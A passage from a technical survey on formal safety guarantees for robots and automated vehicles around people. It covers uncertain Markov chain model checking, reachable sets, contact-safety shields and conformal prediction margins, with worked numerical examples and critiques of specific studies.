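Some searches tailor the other driver to a particular planner. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains an imitation of the planner that takes little compute to run, and uses its gradients to steer another vehicle towards a collision. The search also rewards variety, so it doesn't keep returning the same attack. It takes about 30 GPU hours for each planner, and the program turns the 50 remaining scenes into realistic video.

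In 95.9% of the collisions involving one planner, the system had detected the other vehicle but failed to react properly. Better sensors alone would probably not have prevented those crashes. Training the planner on the generated scenes made it more robust and largely preserved its normal driving. The paper attributes the gain to using scenes aimed at that planner. The retrained planner may have different weaknesses, so an engineer has to build a new imitation of it and repeat the search before drawing conclusions about its safety.

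## Proving limits with probabilistic model checking and reachable sets

Unlike a search, a proof that crashes are impossible, or that their probability is below some limit, has to cover every behaviour the human model allows. Probabilistic model checking can do this and calculate the probability of a crash when the model has a finite number of states. For continuous positions and speeds, reachability analysis calculates all those that a person or vehicle could reach.

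### Markov chains with uncertain probabilities

A Markov chain is a list of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to every other in the next step. These probabilities depend only on the current state. An engineer can't determine them exactly from recordings, so a *convex Markov chain* gives each state a set of possible probabilities. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

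Suppose a distracted driver has a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 of leaving her lane in each step, and stays distracted throughout. Over ten steps, her risk of leaving the lane is between $1 - 0.99^{10}$ (9.6%) and $1 - 0.97^{10}$ (26.3%). At the best estimate of 0.02, the midpoint, the risk is 18.3%. If the specification limits the risk to 20%, the system passes at the best estimate but fails when the checker covers the whole range.

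With more states, the checker works backwards from the bad event. Let $p_k(s)$ be the highest possible probability of reaching a bad state within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is always 1 if $s$ is itself bad. For every other state, $p_0(s) = 0$ and

$$p_{k+1}(s) = \max_{f \in F_s} \sum_{s'} f(s')\, p_k(s')$$

where $F_s$ is the set of possible probabilities for state $s$, and $f(s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$.

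Now suppose the distracted driver can also look up, with a probability between 0.20 and 0.40 in each step, and that she is safe once she does. To find the highest risk, the checker sets the probability of leaving the lane to its maximum, 0.03, and the probability of looking up to its minimum, 0.20. She stays distracted with the remaining probability, 0.77. The risk is 3% over one step, $0.03 + 0.77 \times 0.03$, or 5.3%, over two, and 12.1% over ten. The opposite choices give a minimum risk of 2.4% over ten steps.

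The worst-case probabilities can differ from one step to the next. This can only raise the maximum, so the result is a valid upper bound even if the driver's true probabilities drift within the set.

The size of the set should depend on the amount of data. Suppose an engineer has 100 recorded trajectories that start in the same state, and the driver left the lane in 10 of them. One way to build the set is to keep every $f$ under which these recordings would be nearly as likely as under the best estimate:

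$$\sum_{s'} h(s') \log f(s') \ge \beta$$

where $h(s')$ is the number of recorded moves to $s'$, and a lower threshold $\beta$ makes the set larger. At the usual 95% confidence, the probability of leaving the lane lies between about 5% and 17%. With 100 departures in 1,000 trajectories, the range narrows to between 8% and 12%. An engineer can also give each probability its own interval, but the worst case may then combine several extreme values that the data make unlikely together.

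### The 2014 Berkeley driver study

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) was an early application to real people's driving. Volunteers drove four courses in a simulator while a Kinect camera tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders. The researchers distracted them with a phone app that prompted them to answer calls or send texts, and collected more than an hour of data.

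A clustering program sorted the recordings into 50 kinds of road situation and then into three body poses within each, which made 150 groups. For each group, the researchers ran the steering over the next 1.2 seconds through a simple model of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour, which produced a set of possible trajectories. They used the shares of trajectories that ended in the right lane, in the left lane and off the road as the transition probabilities.

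The researchers then linked these groups into a chain for a two-lane road with a straight section, a right turn, a left turn and another straight section. They built one version with an obstacle just before the right turn and one without. For each driver they calculated the highest and lowest probabilities of four events:

- leaving the road
- finishing without swerving
- finishing without ever leaving the right lane
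- finishing without braking

They did this separately for attentive and distracted driving, using PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, with their own algorithm for the uncertain probabilities.

They reported results for three drivers, all of whom were more likely to leave the road when they were distracted or when there was an obstacle. The effect of distraction varied between drivers. The method also detected differences in driving style. One driver often ended up in the left lane. Two braked often during the manoeuvre, while the third rarely did. When the researchers used single estimates instead of sets, the calculated risk of leaving the road was significantly lower, which they considered too optimistic for assessing threats.

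Their own sets may also have been too small. Their interval formula turns an estimated probability $p_0$ and a confidence level $CL$ into the range from $CL \times p_0$ to $(2 - CL) \times p_0$. At 95%, an estimate of 10% becomes a range from 9.5% to 10.5%, whether it comes from 100 trajectories or 10,000. Their formula for the likelihood method makes the set smaller as the confidence level rises, the reverse of the usual convention. By standard statistical theory, a set built this way at a stated level of 95% has only about a 5% chance of containing the true probabilities. The comparison between attentive and distracted drivers doesn't depend much on this, but the worst-case figures are not the 95% guarantees they appear to be.

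The study is still a useful model for later work because it made attention part of the state. A chain with separate attentive and distracted states can represent why a driver who has refused to yield once is likely to refuse again. But each driver in the study stayed attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre. Sadigh and colleagues left changes of attention to future work, along with combining the driver model with a controller, so their results describe the driver alone, not a closed loop.

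Other kinds of human error need states as well. In *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, Askarpour (2020) reviews models of people who work beside robots and finds that many leave errors out. One classification she discusses includes omitting an action, repeating it, and doing it too early or too late. Adding such errors to a model by hand can produce many false results. Askarpour suggests that probabilities might help, but notes that large enough datasets are scarce. Phone location data, for example, can show that a worker crossed a room, but not that the worker handed an object to a robot's gripper.

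Each addition also makes the model larger. If one driver has 32 possible states, three drivers have 32,768 combinations and five have more than 33 million.

### Asking whether any controller could be safe

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) study human-centred cyber-physical systems (HCPS), in which people and automation share control. They first ask whether any safe controller exists, given what the automation can do and what information it has about the person, whereas a model checker normally tests a controller it is given. If no safe controller exists, the designers have to give the automation more options, such as emergency braking, or a more detailed model of the person.

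The framework first learns a finite-state model of the person. The learning program sends sequences of inputs to a simulated person and records the responses in a table. If two input histories always lead to the same later responses, the program treats them as one state. It then tests the model on random inputs. When the model and the simulated person respond differently, the program adds the example to the table and repeats the process. The method is a version of L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. Unlike passive recording, it can deliberately try unusual situations.

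The second step treats the system as a game between the controller and everything it can't control, including the person. In simplified form, the program first marks every state that violates the specification as losing. It then marks any state from which the controller can't avoid a losing state, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the starting state is still unmarked, a safe controller exists, and the program can find a safe action for each unmarked state.

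Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried this on a car following another along a single lane. They simulated the driver in ACT-R, a psychological model of perception, memory and decision-making. The simulated driver chose an acceleration based on the time gap to the car ahead, and the learning program divided that gap into four levels. The learned model had 13 states and 52 transitions. The automation could accept the driver's choice, prompt the driver to look again, or override the choice and brake. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, found a strategy that kept the driver's car behind the one ahead until it reached its destination.

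This shows that the steps can work together on a small problem, but it is not evidence that the controller would be safe with real drivers. The model has 13 states, four inputs and 52 transitions, so it has exactly one response to each input in each state. The strategy therefore covers a single, perfectly consistent driver. The game included sensor errors but no variation between people, and the specification set no minimum gap between the cars.

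The published extract from a simulation run is also puzzling. In normal mode the car should follow the driver's choice, but in two of the three rows marked as normal, the car accelerates although the driver had chosen to brake or hold her speed. The mismatch may only be due to when the program logged each value.

The framework includes a loop that would run the controller with the full simulated driver, look for violations and use them to improve the learned model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied this loop. They acknowledge that it may never settle on a final model and that tests with real people are still necessary. They also note that this kind of synthesis usually assumes the controller can observe the person's complete mental state, when in practice it has to infer attention from signs such as gaze direction.

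A larger version would be harder to compute. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a review of methods for generating controllers from specifications, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) list the rapid growth in the computation required among the main obstacles to using these methods on real robots. They add that the finite setting has a theoretical advantage. Verification is generally decidable for specifications over discrete states, meaning that an algorithm can always settle the question, but it is generally undecidable for signal temporal logic, which covers continuous signals.

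### Forward and backward reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every state that a person or vehicle could be in after a given time. If $x_0$ is the starting state and $U_H$ is the set of actions the person might take, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\,x(t) \;:\; x(0) = x_0,\;\; u_H(\tau) \in U_H \text{ for all } 0 \le \tau \le t\,\}$$

Suppose the woman in the left-hand lane is driving at 30 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 3. The possible positions of her car span 1.4 metres after half a second and 49.5 metres after three seconds, because the span grows with the square of the time.

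Short horizons therefore keep these sets useful. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Volvo's City Safety system, which works below 35 miles per hour. The system computes where the car itself could be within the next 500 milliseconds and checks that area for obstacles. At higher speeds the set becomes too large, and the system would intervene too often.

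A robot that stays out of everyone's forward set is safe, but this requirement is stricter than necessary because it ignores the robot's ability to react. A backward reachable set contains only the states from which the person could cause a collision despite the robot's best response. A robot that starts outside this set stays safe if, whenever it reaches the edge, it takes the action that keeps it out.

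Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the backward set as a game. Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, for example the gap between two cars minus the smallest acceptable gap. The robot tries to keep the margin large, while the computation assumes that the person does whatever makes it smallest. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin that occurs between time $t$ and the end of the horizon $T$ if both do this perfectly. It satisfies

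$$\min\Big\{\ell(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H} \nabla V \cdot f(x, u_R, u_H)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x)$$

where $f$ now gives the rate at which the state changes. The first term inside the outer brackets ensures that $V$ never exceeds the current margin, so a violation still counts if the cars move apart afterwards. The second tracks how the value changes when the robot and the person make their best moves. The backward set consists of all states where $V(x,0)$ is negative.

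This is the continuous version of marking the losing states in a game. It needs only the limits on the person's actions, not probabilities or a reward function for her.

Computing $V$ takes a lot of time and memory, however. The standard method stores $V$ on a grid, and with 100 values per variable, a scene with four variables needs 100 million grid points and one with six needs a trillion. Two cars that can both steer and change speed have eight variables between them, although using relative positions reduces the number. Some researchers avoid the grid by training a neural network to approximate $V$. But an error in the approximation near the edge of the set could mark a dangerous state as safe, so the engineer has to bound the error before relying on the result as a proof.

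### How limits on people set the forbidden region

In the original lane change, the car is at its top speed and can't pull away, so each extra second the designer allows for the woman behind to start braking adds 5 metres to the forbidden gaps.

A car that follows a human driver has more control. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the automated car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and it reacts instantly. If the driver ahead can brake at up to $b_H$, the two cars need a gap of at least

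$$\frac{25^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{6} - \frac{1}{b_H}\right) \text{ metres}$$

which is the difference between their stopping distances.

| Hardest braking assumed for the driver ahead | Forbidden gaps |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | none |
| 8 m/s² | below 13.0 m |
| 10 m/s² | below 20.8 m |
| Could stop instantly, for example by hitting something | below 52.1 m |

If the automated car needs half a second to react, the minimum rises by another 12.5 metres in every row. The engineer's choice of limit therefore determines whether the car can drive in dense traffic.

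A physical limit, based on tyres and brakes, covers almost anything a driver could do, so a proof that uses it rarely becomes invalid. A limit drawn from recordings gives a smaller forbidden region, but a driver may exceed that limit. If nobody in the recordings braked harder than 6 metres per second squared, the engineer might allow the automated car to follow 5 metres behind another car. If the driver ahead then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the automated car hits her car after 2.2 seconds, at a relative speed of 4.5 metres per second. This can happen even though the proof's mathematics is correct, because the proof assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared.

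### Sets drawn from recorded behaviour

Driggs-Campbell and her co-authors wanted sets that are smaller than the physical ones but still contain most of what drivers do. Their *empirical reachable set* is the smallest region that contains a chosen share $\alpha$ of the recorded trajectories:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \text{area}(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{x_i \in \Delta\} \ge \alpha$$

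where the sum counts how many of the $N$ trajectories stay inside the region $\Delta$. An optimiser decides which trajectories to leave out and draws an upper and a lower boundary around the rest. Trying every combination would be far too slow. Excluding four out of 100 trajectories took 311 seconds that way, compared with 0.04 seconds for the optimiser.

Drivers behave very differently depending on what they intend, so the method computes a separate set for each mode of driving. The researchers collected 1,000 lane changes from ten people in a simulator and used the indicator to mark when each driver switched from lane keeping to lane changing. They then trained a classifier to recognise this switch based on the surrounding traffic.

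They tested the sets on validation trajectories and compared their size with that of a generic set based on the car's current speed.

| Share of recordings kept | Lane keeping: trajectories fully inside | Lane keeping: reduction in size | Lane changing: trajectories fully inside | Lane changing: reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 64% | 84% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
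| 50% | 31% | 91% | 48% | 75% |

The lane-keeping set was 64% smaller than the generic set and missed only 2% of the trajectories. The lane-changing set was almost as large as the generic one but missed 16%. In both modes, leaving out a tenth of the recordings made the set miss more than a quarter of the validation trajectories. A set that contains 90% of the data used to build it may therefore contain a much smaller share of new trajectories.

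If each driver has a 2% chance of leaving the set and encounters are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 drivers leaves it. Leaving the set does not necessarily mean crashing, and the distances were often small. For the lane-keeping set that contained all the recordings, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues report a cumulative distance outside the boundary of 0.14 metres. For lane changing it was 0.99 metres, which is enough to matter when two cars are side by side.

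The choice of which recordings to leave out is also a problem for safety. The researchers acknowledge that minimising the area removes trajectories with extreme steering first. A safety check should cover drivers who swerve in particular. The researchers also warn that the sets depend heavily on recognising the right mode. If the classifier labels a driver as keeping her lane when she has begun to leave it, the planner will use the wrong set.

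Once a person leaves a data-based set, the proof no longer rules out a collision, and the robot may already be too close to avoid one. The robot can still use such a set for efficiency, for example by switching to a larger set when a person leaves the small one, or by adding a margin based on past prediction errors. If it switches sets, it has to keep enough distance to stay safe during the switch.

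### Robots within reach of people

Robot arms move more slowly than cars and can stop within a short distance, which makes physical limits more practical. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) combines such limits with a robot that learns by trial and error. A shield checks the learned controller's actions, using fast reachability analysis of both the person and the arm to guarantee that the arm stops completely before the person is within its range.

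A shield of this kind needs a verified way to stop at every moment. Before the arm carries out the next short piece of its plan, the shield adds a stopping movement to the end of that piece and checks whether the person could reach the arm before it has stopped. If she can't, the arm proceeds. Otherwise, it carries out the stopping movement verified in the previous check. For example, if a hand can move at 2 metres per second and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the hand can cover 0.6 metres before the arm stops. The arm must therefore begin to stop while the hand is at least 0.6 metres from any point the arm will pass through.

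Because the shield checks every action, the learned controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with recorded human movements. The shield also improved learning, because collisions no longer cut training runs short. Its guarantee holds only if the person moves within the assumed limits and the sensors detect them in time.

In some jobs, such as helping someone to dress, a robot cannot avoid contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows contact as long as it is gentle. Its system, SARA shield, uses reachability analysis to determine whether a contact could clamp part of the body or would leave it free to move away. Clamping can produce much higher forces. For each type of contact, the shield verifies that the robot arm's kinetic energy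 is below the pain and injury thresholds for the part of the body it might touch.

Kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. If a 4-kilogram part of the arm has to stay below 0.5 joules, it can move at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the limit for clamping were a quarter as high, the arm would have to slow to 0.25 metres per second near a table edge, but could still move at 0.5 metres per second in open space. In Thumm and colleagues' experiments, SARA shield met the contact limits and let the robot perform significantly better than existing methods.

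Both shields work without predicting what the person will do. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, combine gentle contact with a learned human model. Their planner accepts a movement if it avoids the person or if any collision would be harmless. To measure the severity of a collision, they use

$$\Omega = \frac{(e+1)\,\|v_R - v_H\|}{1/m_R + 1/m_H}$$

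where $v_R$ and $v_H$ are the velocities of the robot and the person's hand, $m_R$ and $m_H$ are their masses, and $e$ describes how strongly they bounce apart. If the robot's mass is 4 kilograms, the hand's is 1 kilogram and $e$ is 0.5, a limit of 0.6 allows a difference in velocity of 0.5 metres per second. The robot can therefore move faster if it moves with the hand.

The human model predicts how the hand will move in the next step, given the positions of the hand and the robot. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a predicted value $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, which is larger where there are few data. If $g$ is the person's true movement, the theory provides a factor $\beta$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

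$$|\mu - g| \le \beta\sigma$$

holds in every situation within the workspace. The planner uses these limits to build regions that contain the hand's possible positions and velocities over the next few steps. It then looks for a plan that is safe for all of them and ends with the robot at rest. If it can't find one, the robot continues with the previous plan and stops at the end.

The guarantee covers the whole time the robot operates. Many other methods guarantee safety separately for each step, which is much weaker. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 37%.

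In return, Li and colleagues have to make three strong assumptions about people. They assume that a person always moves in the same way when the hand and the robot are in the same positions, that her movement varies smoothly with those positions even during a collision, and that stopping the robot always leaves her safe. The first assumption is doubtful for anyone who gets tired, changes her mind or is talking to someone else.

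They compared their planner with a version that had to avoid all contact. In simulations with 15 kinds of human behaviour, neither planner caused an unsafe collision, and the one that allowed contact reached its goal in significantly fewer steps. They then had a real robot pull a sleeveless jacket onto one volunteer's arm. When the gripper had to stay within 8 centimetres of the arm, the planner that allowed contact needed 11 steps and 29 seconds. The version that avoided contact needed 49 steps and 224 seconds, because it could not stay both close to the arm and outside the region where the arm might be.

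For these experiments, Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 because the value the theory requires would have made the predicted regions too large for the robot to finish its tasks. The safety proof therefore doesn't apply to the robot that dressed the volunteer.

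## Calibrating predictions with conformal methods

To bound where a person's hand could be, Li and colleagues had to assume that people move smoothly and consistently. Conformal prediction doesn't require this assumption. It uses the past errors of any predictor, including a neural network, to put a margin around new predictions, with a stated chance of covering what people do. It does assume that new encounters resemble the recorded ones, and a robot can make that assumption false by changing its own behaviour.

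### From past errors to a margin

The engineer sets aside recorded encounters that were not used to fit the human model. For each encounter, the model predicts where the person will be, for example one second ahead, and the engineer measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The engineer takes a high quantile of these errors as the margin, and the robot keeps that much extra distance from the predicted position.

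With $k$ errors and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, the margin is the $p$th smallest error, where

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

For 999 errors and 95% coverage, $p = 1000 \times 0.95$, so the margin is the 950th smallest error.

This works if the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new encounter's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. Independent encounters from the same source are exchangeable, but consecutive moments of one encounter generally are not, so each of the 999 errors should come from a different encounter.

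A planner usually needs the margin to hold at several future steps at once. The simplest method is a union bound, which divides the tolerated failure probability among the steps. With ten steps, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of failure, and its margin becomes the 995th smallest error for that step.

In the lane change, this decides whether the car can merge. The human model predicts that the gap will settle at 3.75 metres, and the specification requires two metres, which leaves 1.75 metres for error. Suppose the errors at each step follow an exponential distribution with a mean of half a metre. The plan then passes if the error bound is the 950th smallest error, about 1.50 metres, but fails if it is the 995th smallest, about 2.65 metres.

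The union bound is often stricter than necessary, because a driver who brakes late will be ahead of her predicted position at many steps in a row. The engineer can instead record only the largest error in each encounter and take the 950th smallest of those. However, the margin is then as wide for the near future as for the distant future, unless the engineer rescales the errors first.

The number of recordings also limits how many steps the method can cover. With 999 errors and a union bound at 95%, the margin for 50 steps is the largest recorded error, and for more than 50 steps it is infinite.

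The 95% is also an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have collected. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a formula for the coverage that one particular set provides. For 999 errors, the formula gives 99% confidence that the margin covers at least about 93% of new encounters.

### A planner that keeps the margin

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds these margins into a planner. At each step, the planner computes a new path that stays outside the margins around the pedestrians' predicted positions. The paper proves that the robot stays safe for the whole run with the chosen probability, provided the planner always finds such a path and the robot's actions don't change how people move.

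They tested it on simulated pedestrians. One test used ORCA, a standard algorithm in which simulated people steer to avoid one another. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, a 95% target and 20 steps, the margins contained 498 of 500 new trajectories, or 99.6%. Coverage above the target is expected with a union bound. Replanning reduced the average cost of the robot's path from 414 to 367, because predictions improve as the predicted moment gets closer.

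The other test put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car broke the distance requirement in one of 100 runs, within the 5% allowed. The proof doesn't fully cover this test, however. Each run lasted 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues calibrated for only 30 because they had too few trajectories. They also used the smallest margin found for each prediction distance, and let the planner violate a margin when it could find no other path.

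Both tests used previously recorded pedestrian trajectories. The pedestrians couldn't respond to the robot, so the assumption that it doesn't affect people held automatically. The researchers argue that the assumption holds approximately for a car that drives conservatively, and acknowledge that it can fail when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian. An interaction-aware planner violates the assumption by design, because it chooses actions for their effect on people.

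### Correcting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin as errors come in. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, replace the fixed failure probability with a value $\delta_t$ that changes at every step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target, $\gamma$ sets how fast the margin adapts, and $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the margin. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

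Even without exchangeability, this rule brings the share of misses toward 5% in the long run, whatever people do. If $\delta_t$ starts at 0.05 in this example, average coverage over the first 600 steps (one minute at ten steps per second) is at least 94%.

However, an average over time can hide a few dangerous seconds. Suppose a car drives for 57 seconds in thinning traffic and its predictions keep improving, so none of its 570 prediction errors exceeds the margin. By then, $\delta_t$ has risen to 0.335, and the margin covers only about two thirds of recent errors. Another driver then cuts in, and all 30 predictions over the next three seconds miss. Over the full minute, exactly 5% of predictions missed, as intended, but all the misses came during the cut-in, when the margin mattered.

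The theorem also applies only to predictions one step ahead, which in this example means a tenth of a second. For a prediction three seconds ahead, the car has to wait three seconds to learn whether the prediction missed. Dixit and colleagues use these delayed errors to set the margins for longer-range predictions, but those margins have no guarantee. They tested the planner on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee, which moves unpredictably but does not react to the drone's plans.

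*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that the long warm-up makes the adaptive guarantee impractical for a robot moving through a crowd. A pedestrian may be within range for only a few seconds, which is too short for a guarantee about the long-run average to be of much use.

### When the margin changes how people move

Suppose an engineer records encounters with a car that has no safety margin, calculates from the prediction errors that it needs one of 1.50 metres, and adds it. The car now merges later and into larger gaps. Some drivers who used to brake for it may keep their speed, and others may accelerate to close the gap. The original errors came from drivers reacting to the car's earlier behaviour, so they are no longer exchangeable with the errors in new encounters.

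The resulting margin can be too wide or too narrow. Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that crossed a circular area while avoiding one another, and tested each method in 200 runs. A miss means a vehicle's true position lay outside the margin. A run counts as a success if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions.

| Method | Two vehicles: misses (target 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: misses (target 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
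|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, with the predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, a single calibration made the robot so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. When three vehicles all used margins, a single calibration missed four times as often as intended. An engineer who checked only the original recordings would not have noticed either problem.

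### Recalibrating until the margin settles

The repeated methods in the table run the robot with its current margin, collect new errors, calculate a new margin from them, and repeat. Each used four rounds of 250 calibration trajectories, for the same total of 1,000 as the single calibration.

Whether this process settles depends on how strongly people react. Suppose that when the robot uses a margin of $r$ metres, the new data give a required margin of $1.2 - 0.5r$ metres. Starting from zero, successive rounds give 1.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75 metres, and the margin approaches 0.8. If each extra metre reduced the required margin by 1.5 metres instead, every round would overshoot by more than the one before.

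Binny and Dixit proved that the process converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than one. The first is how much the margin changes when behaviour changes, and the second is how much behaviour changes when the margin changes. They argue that the first is at most one under mild conditions. The second depends on how others react to the robot, and nobody can determine it from recordings made with the old planner.

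Their own three-vehicle test suggests that the condition can fail. When they continued past the stopping point without retraining the predictor, the margins began to change again, and they concluded that the settled point was unstable. The method's 11% miss rate was also slightly above its target.

The guarantee doesn't apply until the margin settles. In the three-vehicle test, the first calibrated margin failed to cover 41% of positions, or 71% when the method also retrained the predictor. Those early rounds should be run in a simulator or on a test track.

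Huang, Ji and colleagues do all the rounds in simulation while the robot operates. Before each move, their program plans a path, simulates a crowd reacting to it, calculates a margin from the prediction errors and plans again. It repeats this until the path and margin settle or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The method is fast enough for practical use, and the researchers report a good balance between efficiency and consideration for pedestrians in simulated crowds.

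However, their simulated people follow ORCA, so the guarantee holds for real people only if they react to robots as ORCA predicts. The method therefore again depends on a human model, which conformal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. The program also treats errors from overlapping stretches of the same simulated walk as exchangeable, which is doubtful.

### Bounding the reaction

Another remedy is to widen the margin in advance by the most that people's behaviour could change. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, assume that when the robot changes its plan, nobody's path changes by more than a constant multiple of the change in the plan.

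Let $r_j$ be the current margin and $q_j$ the quantile of the errors observed while using it. Let $\kappa$ be the most that a person's path can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the margin. A safe new margin has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$$

If the robot starts with a margin of 2 metres, its prediction errors require only 0.8 metres, and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the smallest safe choice is 1.2 metres. Reducing the margin from 2 to 1.2 metres could shift people's paths by up to 0.4 metres, which must be added to the 0.8 metres required for prediction errors. The margin shrinks further in later rounds. If the first margin was safe and the planner can find a path, the robot is safe with the stated probability in every round, including those before the margin settles. Calculating the margin this way requires $\kappa$ below 1, and the proof that it converges requires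 $\kappa$ below one third.

In one simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, and the predictor was deliberately designed to ignore this. The target was 90% coverage, with 1,000 runs in each round. The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues kept coverage at the target while the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres. With recalibration but no extra allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and eventually recovered. Margins calibrated only once stayed at about 0.54 metres and gave almost no coverage. The bound therefore matters most while the robot's behaviour is changing, such as after a software update.

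A second simulation, with one quadcopter flying among five others, was less informative. The new method reduced the margin from 8 metres to about 1, but no method caused a collision. The researchers explain that the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions together, so changes in the robot's plan had little effect on them. The researchers also set $\kappa$ to 0.6, which is too high for their convergence proof to apply.

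The assumption of smooth reactions is hard to accept for drivers, who often choose between yielding and going first. Suppose a driver yields if the car merges at least 10 metres ahead of her, and otherwise accelerates past it. Moving the merge from 10.1 metres to 9.9 makes her accelerate instead of yield, as would any smaller move across the threshold, so no constant multiple of the change in plan can bound the change in her path.

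Even for smooth reactions, the constant can be too large to use, because the proof adds up the possible effects of a change over the whole plan. If a deviation can grow by 5% at each step, a small push repeated over 50 steps can add up to about 209 times its original size. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow engineers to estimate the constant from data instead, but an estimate can miss the strongest reaction. The method also needs many runs of the same plan in the same kind of encounter, which a delivery robot in one corridor could collect more easily than a car that meets each driver once.

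### Allowing for other changes

An engineer can also allow for a change in behaviour without modelling its cause. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between old and new encounters. Calibrating for 98% coverage on the old data then guarantees 95% on the new. With 999 errors, the margin rises from the 950th smallest error to the 980th. If the difference could be 5 points, no finite margin can guarantee 95% coverage. The recordings can't show how large the difference will be, so the engineer has to justify the limit some other way.

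Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, track the change using a measurable condition, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce trajectories for any value of that condition. The robot observes the current value, generates matching data and calibrates its margin on that data. They report that this kept the robot safe under various changes in the ORCA simulator. The approach assumes that the measured condition accounts for the change in behaviour and that the generated trajectories resemble real ones. Traffic density is easy to measure, but the car can't use it to predict how drivers will respond to bolder merging.

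### Calibrating a safety function

A position error doesn't always matter for safety. If a pedestrian who was predicted to stand still walks around a robot at a constant distance, her predicted position is wrong but the robot is no closer to hitting her. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate the error of a safety function instead of the position error.

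Their function is $h = d^2 - R^2$, where $d$ is the distance between robot and person and $R$ is the minimum distance, set to 1 metre. A control barrier function is a safety function that limits how fast the robot may approach danger. Apart from a small correction for time steps, the rule here is

$$B = \frac{dh}{dt} + h \ge 0$$

At 2 metres, $h$ is 3 and the gap may close at up to 0.75 metres per second. At 1 metre, it must not close.

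The true value of $B$ depends on what the person does next, so the robot has to use a predicted value $\hat B$. It requires $\hat B$ to be at least $\lambda$, a safety margin. The loss is the part of the error that the margin doesn't cover:

$$L(\lambda) = \max\big(0,\; |B - \hat B| - \lambda\big)$$

An error of 0.9 with a margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.5. Because the formula uses the absolute error, a person who backs away faster than predicted also adds to the loss.

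Conformal risk control limits the expected loss, whereas ordinary conformal prediction limits how often an error exceeds a margin. The program chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the average loss on the calibration data, plus a correction for the limited sample, is at most $\alpha$. It weights the samples unequally because successive moments of an encounter aren't exchangeable. The expected loss in a new case is then at most $\alpha + \beta$, where $\beta$ measures how far the data depart from exchangeability. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ is hard to calculate, but expect it to be small if behaviour changes gradually.

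To turn this into a probability, they use Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and averages 0.01 can exceed 1 at most 1% of the time. In general,

$$\Pr(L > \epsilon) \le \frac{\alpha + \beta}{\epsilon}$$

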